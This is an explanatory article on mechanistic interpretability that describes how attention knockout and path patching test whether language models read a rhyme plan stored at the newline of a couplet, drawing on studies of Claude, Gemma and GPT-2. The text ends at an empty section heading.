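# Attention knockout and path patching as tests of whether later tokens read a stored plan

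## What does it mean for a later token to read a stored plan?

Attention knockout and path patching are ways to find out how information moves inside a language model by interfering with the model while it runs. Attention knockout blocks the links through which later words take in information from an earlier point in the text, and path patching alters the information that travels along one chosen route. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, use both methods to test, among other things, whether a model plans. A language model produces text one piece at a time, but when it writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on the closing rhyme before it writes the first word of the closing line. If so, the model's internal state at an early point in the text must contain some trace of the rhyme, and the computation behind the later words must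 use that trace. Alternatively, the model may work out the rhyme again from the text whenever it needs it.

Most of the direct evidence comes from couplets, and one couplet recurs throughout the literature. Given the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This report calls the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme, the cue word. In this poem the cue word is "it", although the rhyme spans both words of "grab it".

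### How information moves between tokens

Models of this kind are transformers, which work on tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and special characters such as the newline at the end of a line of verse). A position is the place of one token in the text, together with the internal states that the model computes there. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position its residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes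 it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position *i*, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query *q*(*i*), a key *k*(*i*) and a value *v*(*i*). It multiplies the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* to get a score, and it converts the scores into positive weights *A*(*i*, *j*) that add up to one. It then adds the following to the residual stream at position *i*:

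output(*i*) = *W* × [*A*(*i*, 1) *v*(1) + *A*(*i*, 2) *v*(2) + … + *A*(*i*, *i*) *v*(*i*)]

Here *W* is a matrix the head learned in training. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and values determine what that information is. An attention edge is the link through which one head at a later position takes in information from an earlier one, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is the edge's weight. Researchers say a later position "reads" an earlier one when some head gives the earlier position weight and adds a transformed copy of that position's value to the later residual stream.

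The sum in the formula stops at *i*, so each position takes in only itself and earlier positions. Adding new words therefore never changes the states at earlier positions, and the software that runs the model can cache their keys and values instead of computing them again. Suppose the model has just written "starving". The newest position starts out with the vector for "starving" and nothing else about the poem. Computation at the newline, six words back, can affect the next word only through the words it has already helped to choose, which are now part of the text, or through attention to cached keys and values. Attention may take several steps, as when a head at "like" reads the newline and a head at "starving" then reads "like".

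The same restriction applies to the first line of the poem. The position of "starving" has no information about "grab it" until an attention head moves it there. A model that works out the rhyme afresh would therefore also need attention, to read the cue word. Storage and recomputation differ in which earlier position supplies the information and in how much of the work was already done there. Layer order also limits what a later token can read. A head in layer 20 computes its keys and values from the residual stream entering that layer, so a result that first forms at the newline in layer 30 can reach later positions only through heads in layers after 30.

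The candidate plan position is the earlier position that researchers suspect holds the plan, in most studies the newline after the first line. A write edge is an attention edge that carries information into this position, for instance from the cue word to the newline. A read edge carries information from the candidate plan position to a later position. Recomputation means deriving the planned content again at a later position from the original text, without using a stored result.

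### The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The claim that a model stores a rhyme at the newline comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They trained an auxiliary network with 30 million features to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature is a component that is active on few inputs and that a person can often label, such as one for the word "rabbit". They then drew attribution graphs, which show which features raised the activity of which others on the way to a given output.

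In the graph, features on the cue word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline, before the second line had begun. The candidate features then fed features at the last position that promote the output "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme sound and features for the meaning of the line combining at the end to favour "rabbit".

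A graph of this kind describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at one position after another. The intervention changed the probability of the final word only when they applied it at the newline. In a further experiment, they let the model rewrite the whole second line under the intervention, which implies that the first experiment had kept the original words in place. If so, the words between the newline and the rhyme were the same with and without the steering, and its effect must have reached the last word through attention.

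The "rabbit" features also affected words in the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", they promoted features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model no longer led up to a comparison with an animal and wrote a line that ends in "a powerful habit". This is the best evidence in the study that the newline held something more specific than a sound. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme, so if the newline had carried only the sound, there would have been nothing particular to "rabbit" to suppress. The evidence is weaker because the researchers suppressed the features by pushing them below zero, which puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce.

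To test how general the effect is, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line that ended in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One of the successes they print ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to partly represent the animal as well as the word.

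They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either their features did not cover the words in question or the model does not always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that they did not document the numerical strength of the steering, which makes the result harder to compare with later attempts on open models. He also separates three claims that the experiment combines: the intervention works at a single position, this position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation if the position were the one just before the rhyme.

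The more important gap for the question of reading concerns attention. Lindsey and colleagues held the attention weights fixed at their values in the original model, so their graphs do not explain why a head attends where it does. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out that attention carries all interaction between features at different positions, and that the earlier graphs added up the heads' contributions without showing which head mattered. They extended the graphs to show both which heads matter and why they attend where they do. The original rhyme experiment shows that a change at the newline reaches the end of the line, but it does not identify the read edges or show whether the last position read the newline directly or through a position in between.

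### Four accounts of a correct rhyme

A couplet that rhymes gives no hint of how the model found the rhyme. At least four accounts are possible.

1. Stored choice: at the newline the model computes a candidate for the closing word, such as "rabbit", and later positions read that candidate from the newline.
2. Stored sound: the newline holds a copy of the cue word's sound, which a write edge has brought over, and no particular word. Later positions read the sound there and find a word to fit it.
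3. Return to the cue word: later positions attend to "grab it" itself and derive the rhyme from it. What the newline holds makes no difference.
4. Late choice: the model composes the line without any closing word in its internal states and picks one only when it has to write it.

The literature usually calls late choice improvisation, and at least one model seems to work that way on this poem. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched the computation behind each earlier word for a feature that pointed to a later word and, when suppressed, changed the words leading up to it, but found none. Features that favour "habit" had a causal effect only at the final step, where features for the sound of the cue word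 and for compulsion ("had to grab") were also active. Their method would miss a plan that its features do not represent, and the researchers call improvisation a working hypothesis.

The accounts listed above overlap. Late choice concerns when the model settles on a word, while the other accounts mostly concern where the information comes from. A model that chooses late still needs to get the sound from somewhere, and it could take it from the newline or from the cue word. A model that returns to the cue word could also choose early. At "like", it could derive "rabbit" from "grab it" and write a comparison to suit, then derive "rabbit" again at "starving". The line would lead up to its rhyme even though no position had read a stored plan. The influence of "rabbit" on the middle of the line is therefore weak evidence for storage by itself. Better evidence for storage in Claude 3.5 Haiku is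 that changing the newline was enough to redirect the line.

A single model may also do several of these things at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways on almost every prompt they studied. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) suspect the same of rhyme in some open models, where steering at the newline worked a little less well than steering at the cue word. They conjecture that some information flows directly from the cue word to later positions, bypassing the newline.

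### Forward and backward planning

In forward planning, an earlier state causes the model to produce a later word. In backward planning, that state also shapes the words leading up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both for planning. A model that has received *n* tokens must hold a representation of some token or concept *t* that causes it to produce *t* at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1, and to write a context in which *t* fits.

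Their examples show why the second condition is there. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the position of "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model can predict the intervening "is" without representing the capital's name. In the second example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant", so the model must choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun that determines the article. If the representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an", the model is planning backward.

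Maar and colleagues define forward planning differently, as the creation of representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal word. They call the planning successful only if these representations help cause the model to produce the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely. On the stored-sound account, the newline holds a rhyme sound, which is a property of the goal word and so satisfies this definition. It is doubtful whether it satisfies that of Hanna and Ameisen, who require a specific token or concept. Two studies using these different definitions could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree on whether the model plans.

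### Decodable information and used information

The easiest way to look for a plan is to decode it. A researcher records the state at the newline for many couplets, trains a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the closing rhyme from that state, and tests it on new couplets. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about the rhyme, but the model may not use that information.

A probe can find the rhyme sound in the newline's state even if no later computation uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) attribute this to passive attention accumulation, in which heads at the newline attend strongly to the cue word, for whatever reason, and so carry the rhyme sound into the newline's state. In most of the open models they tested, a probe could recover the rhyme from the newline, but replacing the newline's state hardly changed what the model wrote. Newlines are a likely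 place for such information to collect anyway, since Lindsey and colleagues saw models store important information on newlines and other punctuation in tasks unrelated to verse.

Hanna and Ameisen object more generally that future tokens can be predictable because the text is regular, even if no representation of those tokens drives the output. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many future tokens from the model's present state, yet writing the sequence requires no plan.

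To show use, a researcher has to change the state and observe what happens to the words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, both decoded and changed the state on the carrot couplet, using the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. They had trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in ordinary language and another to turn such a description back into a state. When they decoded the state at the newline, the description mentioned a "rabbit" ending. They then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into states and added the difference to the model's own state at the newline only. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,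 about equally often. The steering succeeded roughly half of the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mixed results, including that the plan may be spread over more than one token.

The steering result is evidence that later computation responds to the information at the newline, which a probe could not have shown. It is weaker evidence about how the model works without steering, because a strong enough signal at the newline might redirect a line that would otherwise have taken its rhyme from "grab it". The steering also changed the whole state at the newline, so it did not isolate any of the edges leading from that position.

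## How does attention knockout cut off an earlier position?

An attention head divides its weight among the positions it can read, and attention knockout interferes with this division. For each pair of positions, the head first computes a score:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d* + *M*(*i*, *j*)

Here *q*(*i*) and *k*(*j*) are the query and the key, *d* is the length of these vectors, and *M*(*i*, *j*) is the mask. In an ordinary run it is zero if *j* is position *i* itself or an earlier one, and minus infinity if *j* comes later. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into weights, where *n* is the number of tokens:

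*A*(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / [exp(score(*i*, 1)) + exp(score(*i*, 2)) + … + exp(score(*i*, *n*))]

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight. Attention knockout blocks an earlier position in the same way. To cut the newline off from "starving" in the carrot couplet, a researcher sets *M* to minus infinity for that pair of positions in chosen heads and layers. Those heads then carry no information from the newline to "starving". The text and the model's parameters stay the same, and other positions can still attend to the newline.

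### Origins in research on factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), borrowing the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". Information about Beats Music can reach the last position only through attention edges. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject of the sentence, in all heads and in a window of consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). They slid this window through the network and measured how far the probability of the predicted word fell.

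Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and then use it to extract the right fact from the subject.

In a further experiment on GPT-2, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all tokens of the subject except one. The probability of the prediction typically fell by 50% to 100% when they blocked the subject's last token, but the model usually still made the same prediction when they left that token unblocked. The model had thus gathered information about the subject at its last token, and a later position read it there, much as later words may read a planned rhyme at the newline.

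Geva and colleagues also switched off whole components and found that early MLPs contributed most to assembling facts at the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied a similar knockout to newer models and found that in those based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at this position. A map of information flow in one family of models may therefore be wrong for another. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted attention knockout to state-space models, an alternative to transformers. By 2026 researchers were also using it on models that process images or sound or control robots, and several of the refinements described here come from that work.

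### Where the blocked weight goes

A head's attention weights add up to one, so masking one position redistributes its weight among the others. *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on saving memory in language models, gives the exact rule: if the removed position had weight *a*, every other weight is divided by 1 − *a*. Suppose a head at "starving" gives 0.50 of its weight to the first token of the text, 0.30 to the newline, 0.15 to the cue word and 0.05 to everything else. Masking the newline divides the remaining weights by 0.70. The table compares the result with two other ways to remove the newline's contribution.

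| Intervention | First token | Newline | Cue word | Rest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Mask the newline before the softmax | 0.71 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Set its weight to zero after the softmax | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Replace its value vector | 0.50 | 0.30 (new value) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Masking the newline increases the weight of the cue word by more than 40%. This complicates the test because the cue word is the other possible source of the rhyme. If the model still rhymes after the knockout, that may be because the knockout strengthened the route from the cue word. The distortion grows with the weight of the masked position. Masking a newline with 0.05 of the weight would raise the other weights by about 5%, while masking one with 0.90 would multiply them by ten.

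Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this rescaling, which *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows is the only difference between the two operations. However, the head's weights then add up to 0.70, which never happens in normal operation, so its output may be unusually small. Setting the newline's value vector to zero for this head has the same effect.

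The third option keeps all the attention weights and replaces the value vector at the newline. The replacement can be an average over the newlines of many poems, or it can come from a donor run, in which the same model processes another text. With a donor, the head still receives a newline's value vector at the usual weight, but the vector comes from another poem.

It is easier to compare these variants if one treats masking as a replacement too. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives a formula for the output of a head after the removal of one position. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and leaving out the matrix *W*, it is:

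new output = (old output − *a* × *v*) / (1 − *a*)

Here *v* is the value vector at the removed position. Masking that position gives the same output as keeping all the weights and replacing *v* with the weighted average of the values at the other positions. In the example, the removed position's weight of 0.30 would go to a mixture that is 71% first token, 21% cue word and 7% everything else. Because the mixture includes the cue word, the head may get much the same information as before if the newline holds a copy of the cue word's sound.

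### Masking, zeroing and replacing can disagree

Zeroing a token's value vector does not always have the same effect as masking attention to it, although Geva and colleagues remark that the two block information in effectively the same way. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the variants on a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The first token of its input draws a lot of attention, but its value vector is small and nearly the same in every scene. Across 15 starting situations, the model's planned actions deviated from those of the unaltered model by a median of 0.003 when they copied this token's value vector from another scene, 0.036 when they masked the token, and 0.238 when they set the value vector to zero.

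The edits also affected the robot's success differently. The unaltered model succeeded in 107 of 250 simulated trials. It also succeeded 107 times with the copied value, but 116 times with the mask and 140 times with the value set to zero. The token seems to supply nearly the same value in every scene, so copying it from elsewhere hardly changes anything, while removing it changes the model's behaviour and in this case improves it. A researcher who had only tried zeroing might have concluded that the token carries important information about the scene. These results are weak evidence about language models writing verse, partly because the positions for the robot's movements can attend to one another in both directions.

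Similarly, a newline may hold a rhyme, but it also marks the end of a line, and heads may use it to track the new line's length. Masking the newline removes both kinds of information. If the second line then comes out garbled or too long and fails to rhyme, the cause may be the lost line marker rather than the lost rhyme. Replacing the newline's value with a donor value from a different couplet's newline keeps most of what newlines have in common and changes what is specific to the poem.

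Geva and colleagues found that the first token of the text matters in this general way. Blocking the last position from attending to it usually lowered the probability a lot, whichever token it was. Yet when the last position could attend only to the first token, no attention layer's output favoured the correct answer in any of the GPT-2 prompts. When they repeated their main experiment without blocking the first token, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the rest of the prompt in layers 5 to 20 had consistently lowered the probability by about 20%, but the drop was less than 5% when the first token wasn't blocked. The peaks remained at the same layers, so the main finding held, but a good part of the effect had come from losing access to the first token.

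### Choosing which edges to cut

To specify a knockout, a researcher lists the positions to block from reading (the queries), the positions they can't read from (the keys), and the layers and heads where the block applies. In the carrot couplet, a researcher can cut the write edges or the read edges, or can stop the second line from reading the cue word to test whether later words read it directly.

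Small changes to these lists change what the experiment tests. If "starving" is the only query, the experiment tests whether the last step before the rhyme reads the newline directly. The position of "like" may have read the newline earlier and passed the information on, so testing whether the line reads it at all requires blocking every position in the line. The choice of keys matters too, because if only "it" is masked, later positions can still read "grab", the other half of the rhyme.

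Cutting any set of read edges cannot change the first word of the second line, "His", because the model produces it from the state at the newline, before any later position exists to read that state. If a plan influences that word, some of the plan's effect reaches the rest of the line through the word itself, as ordinary text.

Choosing how many layers to block is a compromise. Geva and colleagues blocked windows of layers because information blocked in one layer may have already crossed in an earlier one. Cutting off the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect. They tried windows of up to 21 layers and found larger drops with wider windows, as they expected, because removing more edges makes it harder for the model to process its input. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), a study of models that process several kinds of input, uses windows of three layers and reports that its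 results hold for other window sizes.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, show how much the window of blocked layers can matter. Their model, Laya, chooses among several options, each with a name and a description, and reads its decision from a marker token in front of each option. To test whether Laya relies on the names, they moved each name to another option's description. A version they had trained further followed the misplaced name in 66.9% of 320 questions. When they blocked the markers from reading the names in layers 14 to 17 (of 28), this fell to 16.2%. Blocking one layer at a time had less effect. Layer 16 reduced the rate most, by 41.2 percentage points, and most layers changed it very little. Blocking all 28 layers brought the rate below 6%. As a control, they blocked the markers from reading the question, the text or the other options, and the rate never moved by more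 than 5.9 points, which shows that the large effect does not come from cutting edges as such.

*VLA-Trace* (2026), another study of robot models, gives a rule for reading such results. If blocking all layers destroys the behaviour but blocking any one narrow window of layers does little harm, the information probably travels through many layers. A large drop from blocking one narrow window points to a bottleneck there.

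Most of these studies block all heads at once. Khan and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a head attended to the names and how much disabling it changed the model's preference for the name, so blocking only the heads that attend most strongly to the candidate plan position may miss heads that matter. The largest effect of any single head was 8.8 points. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests a selected group of heads against an equal number of random heads from the same layers. This would be a sensible control for couplets too.

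Testing every head separately takes a lot of computation. LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, has 1,024 heads, and each one needs a separate test for each word. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the effect from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight would change the word's score. The estimate accounts for the blocked weight moving to other positions.

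### One prediction or a whole line

The simplest version of the experiment keeps the text fixed. The researcher gives the model the poem up to "starving" and compares the probability of "rabbit" with and without the knockout. Similarly, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) supplies the correct answer token by token and measures the drop in average log probability. Both runs contain the same words, so any difference in probability comes from the knockout. In the couplet, however, "His hunger was like a starving" already narrows down the next word. The model may predict "rabbit" from these words even if it has lost access to the plan that helped to produce them.

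Alternatively, the model can write the whole second line with the knockout in place. The words before the rhyme can then change too, so the experiment can also detect backward planning. The researcher has to compare many lines, for instance by the share that end in the right rhyme family (a set of words that rhyme with each other), a measure that Maar and colleagues use for steering. In either version, it makes sense to start with couplets that the model rhymes correctly without intervention. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of models that process sound, restricts its knockouts mainly to such examples because a further change to a wrong answer is hard to interpret.

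Which edges a mask cuts also depends on when it is applied. A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates new tokens one at a time. If the prompt ends with the newline, the write edges form during prefill and the read edges form only during generation. *VLA-Trace* blocks edges in each stage separately, whereas *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of how irrelevant images distract a model, masks them only during prefill. On a couplet, a prefill-only mask could cut the write edges but would leave every read edge intact.

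A knockout can fail if the model reuses states cached before the mask was applied. Suppose the model has already processed the line up to "starving", and the researcher then masks the newline and asks for the next word. The cached states at "His", "hunger" and "like" may already contain information from the newline. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in order to make a model forget a false or harmful passage it has already read. Deleting the passage's cached keys and values and reusing the rest can fail completely, because the passage has influenced the states at all later tokens. Removing it exactly requires processing everything after it again. In a couplet, the mask must therefore be active from the first word of the second line, and the model must recompute that line's states with the mask in place.

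Before the second line begins, deleting the newline's cached keys and values has the same effect as masking attention from all later tokens to the newline in every head and layer, as long as the other tokens keep their position numbers. Overwriting the keys and values with zeros has a different effect. A zero key gives an attention score of zero, and the exponential of zero is one, so the newline would still receive some attention weight but add nothing to the output.

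### Needed or enough

A knockout tests whether the model needs an attention edge. *VLA-Trace* calls it a necessity probe and leaves it to methods such as activation patching, which put information back in, to test whether a pathway is sufficient. If masking the newline stops a model from rhyming, the line depends on something that later positions get from the newline. This could be the rhyme, the landmark or both, and the result does not show that the newline's content alone would produce the rhyme.

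Knocking out an edge may also have little effect because the model can get the same information elsewhere. When Khan and colleagues knocked out layers 14 to 17 on questions with the names in their proper places, accuracy only fell from 90.3% to 90.0%. The markers normally read the names in these layers, but the descriptions pointed to the same answer. The model's reliance on the names was clear only on questions where they were misplaced. An ordinary couplet resembles the questions with properly placed names, since the newline and the cue word agree on the rhyme. A model may also compensate for a knockout through self-repair, in which other components make up for the disabled part, or by routing the information through another position. A rhyme that survives a knockout is therefore weak evidence that nothing was reading the newline.

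Researchers can come closer to testing whether an edge is sufficient by blocking the others. Geva and colleagues counted how often at least one attention layer in GPT-2 wrote an output to the last position that favoured the model's final answer above all other words. This happened for 68.2% of prompts in the unaltered model, and for 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and to the last token of the subject. So these two positions were often sufficient for attention to retrieve the fact, although the model had lost most of its normal input.

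## How does path patching test a single route?

Patching changes the information a route carries, instead of closing the route as attention knockout does. The basic form, activation patching, replaces an internal state in one run of the model (the recipient run) with the matching state from another (the donor run). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over zeroing out components in most situations. Patching lets the researcher choose which information to change and tends to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

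### Patching a whole position

Activation patching works best with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the information the researcher wants to trace. Ma and Rui used pairs such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line with "fear" at the end. To test the newline, a researcher runs the model on the "fear" line and stores the newline's residual stream at one layer, then runs the model on the "fright" line and overwrites the newline's residual stream at that layer with the stored vector. If the next line the model writes now tends to end in a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear", the newline's state at that layer can affect the rhyme.

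The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds where the model stores the language. "Fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same, so swapping them changes the rhyme and little else. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every state has a counterpart at the same position.

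Ma and Rui tested whether the donor's rhyme caused the change or whether any disturbance would have done so. When they inserted a vector of zeros or the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather at the cue word, almost no lines took on the donor's rhyme. With the donor state for "fear", up to 96% of lines took on the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B and up to 90% in Qwen3-32B.

Patching a whole position tests every route out of it at once. If the rhyme changes after a researcher replaces the newline's state at layer 30, the donor's information may have travelled through the first word of the second line, through any read edge in the later layers, or through several positions in turn.

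### Changing one route and holding the others

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate such routes. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the donor run they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. Path patching needs a sender, the component whose output the researcher changes, and a receiver, the component that gets the changed input. The procedure has five steps:

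1. Run the model on both prompts and store its states.
2. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender's output from the donor run, holding all other attention heads at their recipient outputs.
3. Save the query, key or value that the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the recipient prompt once more, give the receiver only the saved query, key or value, and let everything after it run normally.
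5. Compare the result with the ordinary recipient run, and average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route to the receiver that passes through another head. The MLPs in between still respond to the change, so a "direct" route in this sense may pass through them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found three heads that directly raised the score of "Mary" compared with "John", mostly by attending to "Mary" and copying the name. They then took these heads' queries as receivers and found four earlier heads that influenced those queries. When they patched this route, the copying heads attended more to "John". The earlier heads affected the answer by changing where the copying heads attended, which an ordinary patch of the earlier heads' outputs could not have shown. Ma and Rui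 later used a two-stage version of the method to trace the write edges in Gemma-3-27B.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They rewrite the model so that each route has its own copy of the input. Consider a model with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add their output to the residual stream:

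*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

With a separate copy of the input for each of the four routes, this becomes:

*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

Setting only *x*₃ to the donor's input tests the route through the first layer into the second. The first layer's direct contribution to the output, *f*₀(*x*₁), keeps its recipient value. Suppose that *f*₀ doubles its input, *f*₁ squares its input, and the inputs are 1 for the recipient and 2 for the donor. The model's output is then 12 for the recipient and 42 for the donor. Changing only *x*₃ raises the output by 16, and changing only *x*₂, *x*₁ or *x*₀ raises it by 7, 2 or 1. These effects add up to 26, but changing all four inputs raises the output by 30, because *f*₁ squares the sum of *x*₂ and *f*₀(*x*₃). In a language model, too, the effects of single routes need not add up to the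 effect of changing all routes together.

### Patching a read edge

Ma and Rui give "and hoped that dawn would end the night" as a possible second line for "fright". To test a read edge in this line, a researcher can take one head at the last "the" as the receiver. Let *i* be the position of "the", *n* the position of the newline, and *k*′(*n*) and *v*′(*n*) the newline's key and value for this head in the donor run. The head then computes:

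score′(*i*, *n*) = *q*(*i*) · *k*′(*n*) / √*d*

output′(*i*) = *W* × [*A*′(*i*, 1) *v*(1) + … + *A*′(*i*, *n*) *v*′(*n*) + … + *A*′(*i*, *i*) *v*(*i*)]

The weights *A*′ come from a softmax over the new score and the unchanged scores of the other positions. All other heads, and this head at all other positions, still get the recipient's newline. The newline's state doesn't change, so the patch can't act through the first word of the line.

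Overwriting the newline's key and value in the cache affects all later positions, so it does not isolate a single route. It may also affect several heads, because heads can share one set of keys and values. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which each set served four heads, so they recomputed the attention scores of one head at a time and left the shared keys unchanged.

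Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran an experiment much like this one on small transformers they had trained on arithmetic. The prompt gives a number, a base and a digit's place, and the model answers with the digit at that place when the number is written in that base. For example, the last digit of 255 in base 16 is 15. From a donor run, the researchers took the keys and values at the position that specifies the digit's place, and supplied them only to the positions that produce the answer. When the donor prompt asked for a different digit, 68% of answers followed the donor after the researchers patched a single layer (between 43% and 81% in three separately trained models), and 99.8% did after they patched all layers.

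When the donor prompt differed only in the number or only in the base, the answer never changed. Yet a probe could decode quantities that depend on the number and the base from the same position, so the position contained information that the route did not carry to the answer in a form that the model used. A researcher can likewise vary one property of the first line at a time to find out which information at the newline affects later words. Darade and Thorat's models had only ten layers and learned a single task, so routes in a large language model may be less clear-cut.

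A single head may have little effect, so researchers often patch several together. Gandikota and colleagues first tested all 1,152 heads of their model one by one on 200 pairs of prompts and ranked the heads by effect. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to patch together, and they measured the final effect on 500 new pairs. As a control, they patched the same number of random heads from the same layers. If they had reused the earlier pairs for the final test, the chosen heads might have looked important only because they happened to do well on those pairs.

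### Patching only keys or only values

A patch can also replace just the newline's key, which influences the attention weights, or just its value. A value-only patch leaves all attention weights unchanged and alters the head's output by:

change in output = *A*(*i*, *n*) × *W* × [*v*′(*n*) − *v*(*n*)]

If the head gives the newline a weight of 0.30, a value-only patch adds 30% of the difference between the two values (after multiplication by *W*) to the later position. If the weight is close to zero, the patch does almost nothing, even if the donor's value contains a clear rhyme.

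A key-only patch changes the attention weights but keeps the recipient's values. Suppose the newline has a weight of 0.30 and the cue word 0.15, and the donor's key raises the newline's score by 1. After the softmax, these weights become 0.54 and 0.10. The head now attends more to the newline and less to the cue word, but both still provide information about "fright". In a couplet, a key-only patch may therefore strengthen or weaken the original rhyme, but it could hardly supply the new one.

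In other tasks the keys can matter more. Gandikota and colleagues used a model that takes in images and text. They showed it a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and recipient runs used different images and questions about different shapes, arranged so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different letter.

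At the word for the shape, eight heads were made to read the image's keys from the donor run. In 83% of cases, the model then chose the panel that contained the requested shape in the donor's image and answered with the letter in that panel of its own image. When a largely overlapping group of 16 heads read the donor's values instead, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. These heads seem to select the panel, while later heads retrieve the letter. When 32 heads at the last position before the answer read the donor's values, the model answered with the letter from the same panel of the donor's image in 94% of cases.

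*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports a similar result for models that combine attention with recurrent layers. After the researchers disrupted the model's preparation for retrieving a value, restoring only the key recovered much more than restoring the value or the query. If patching only the value has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that a route is unimportant.

### Direct and total effects

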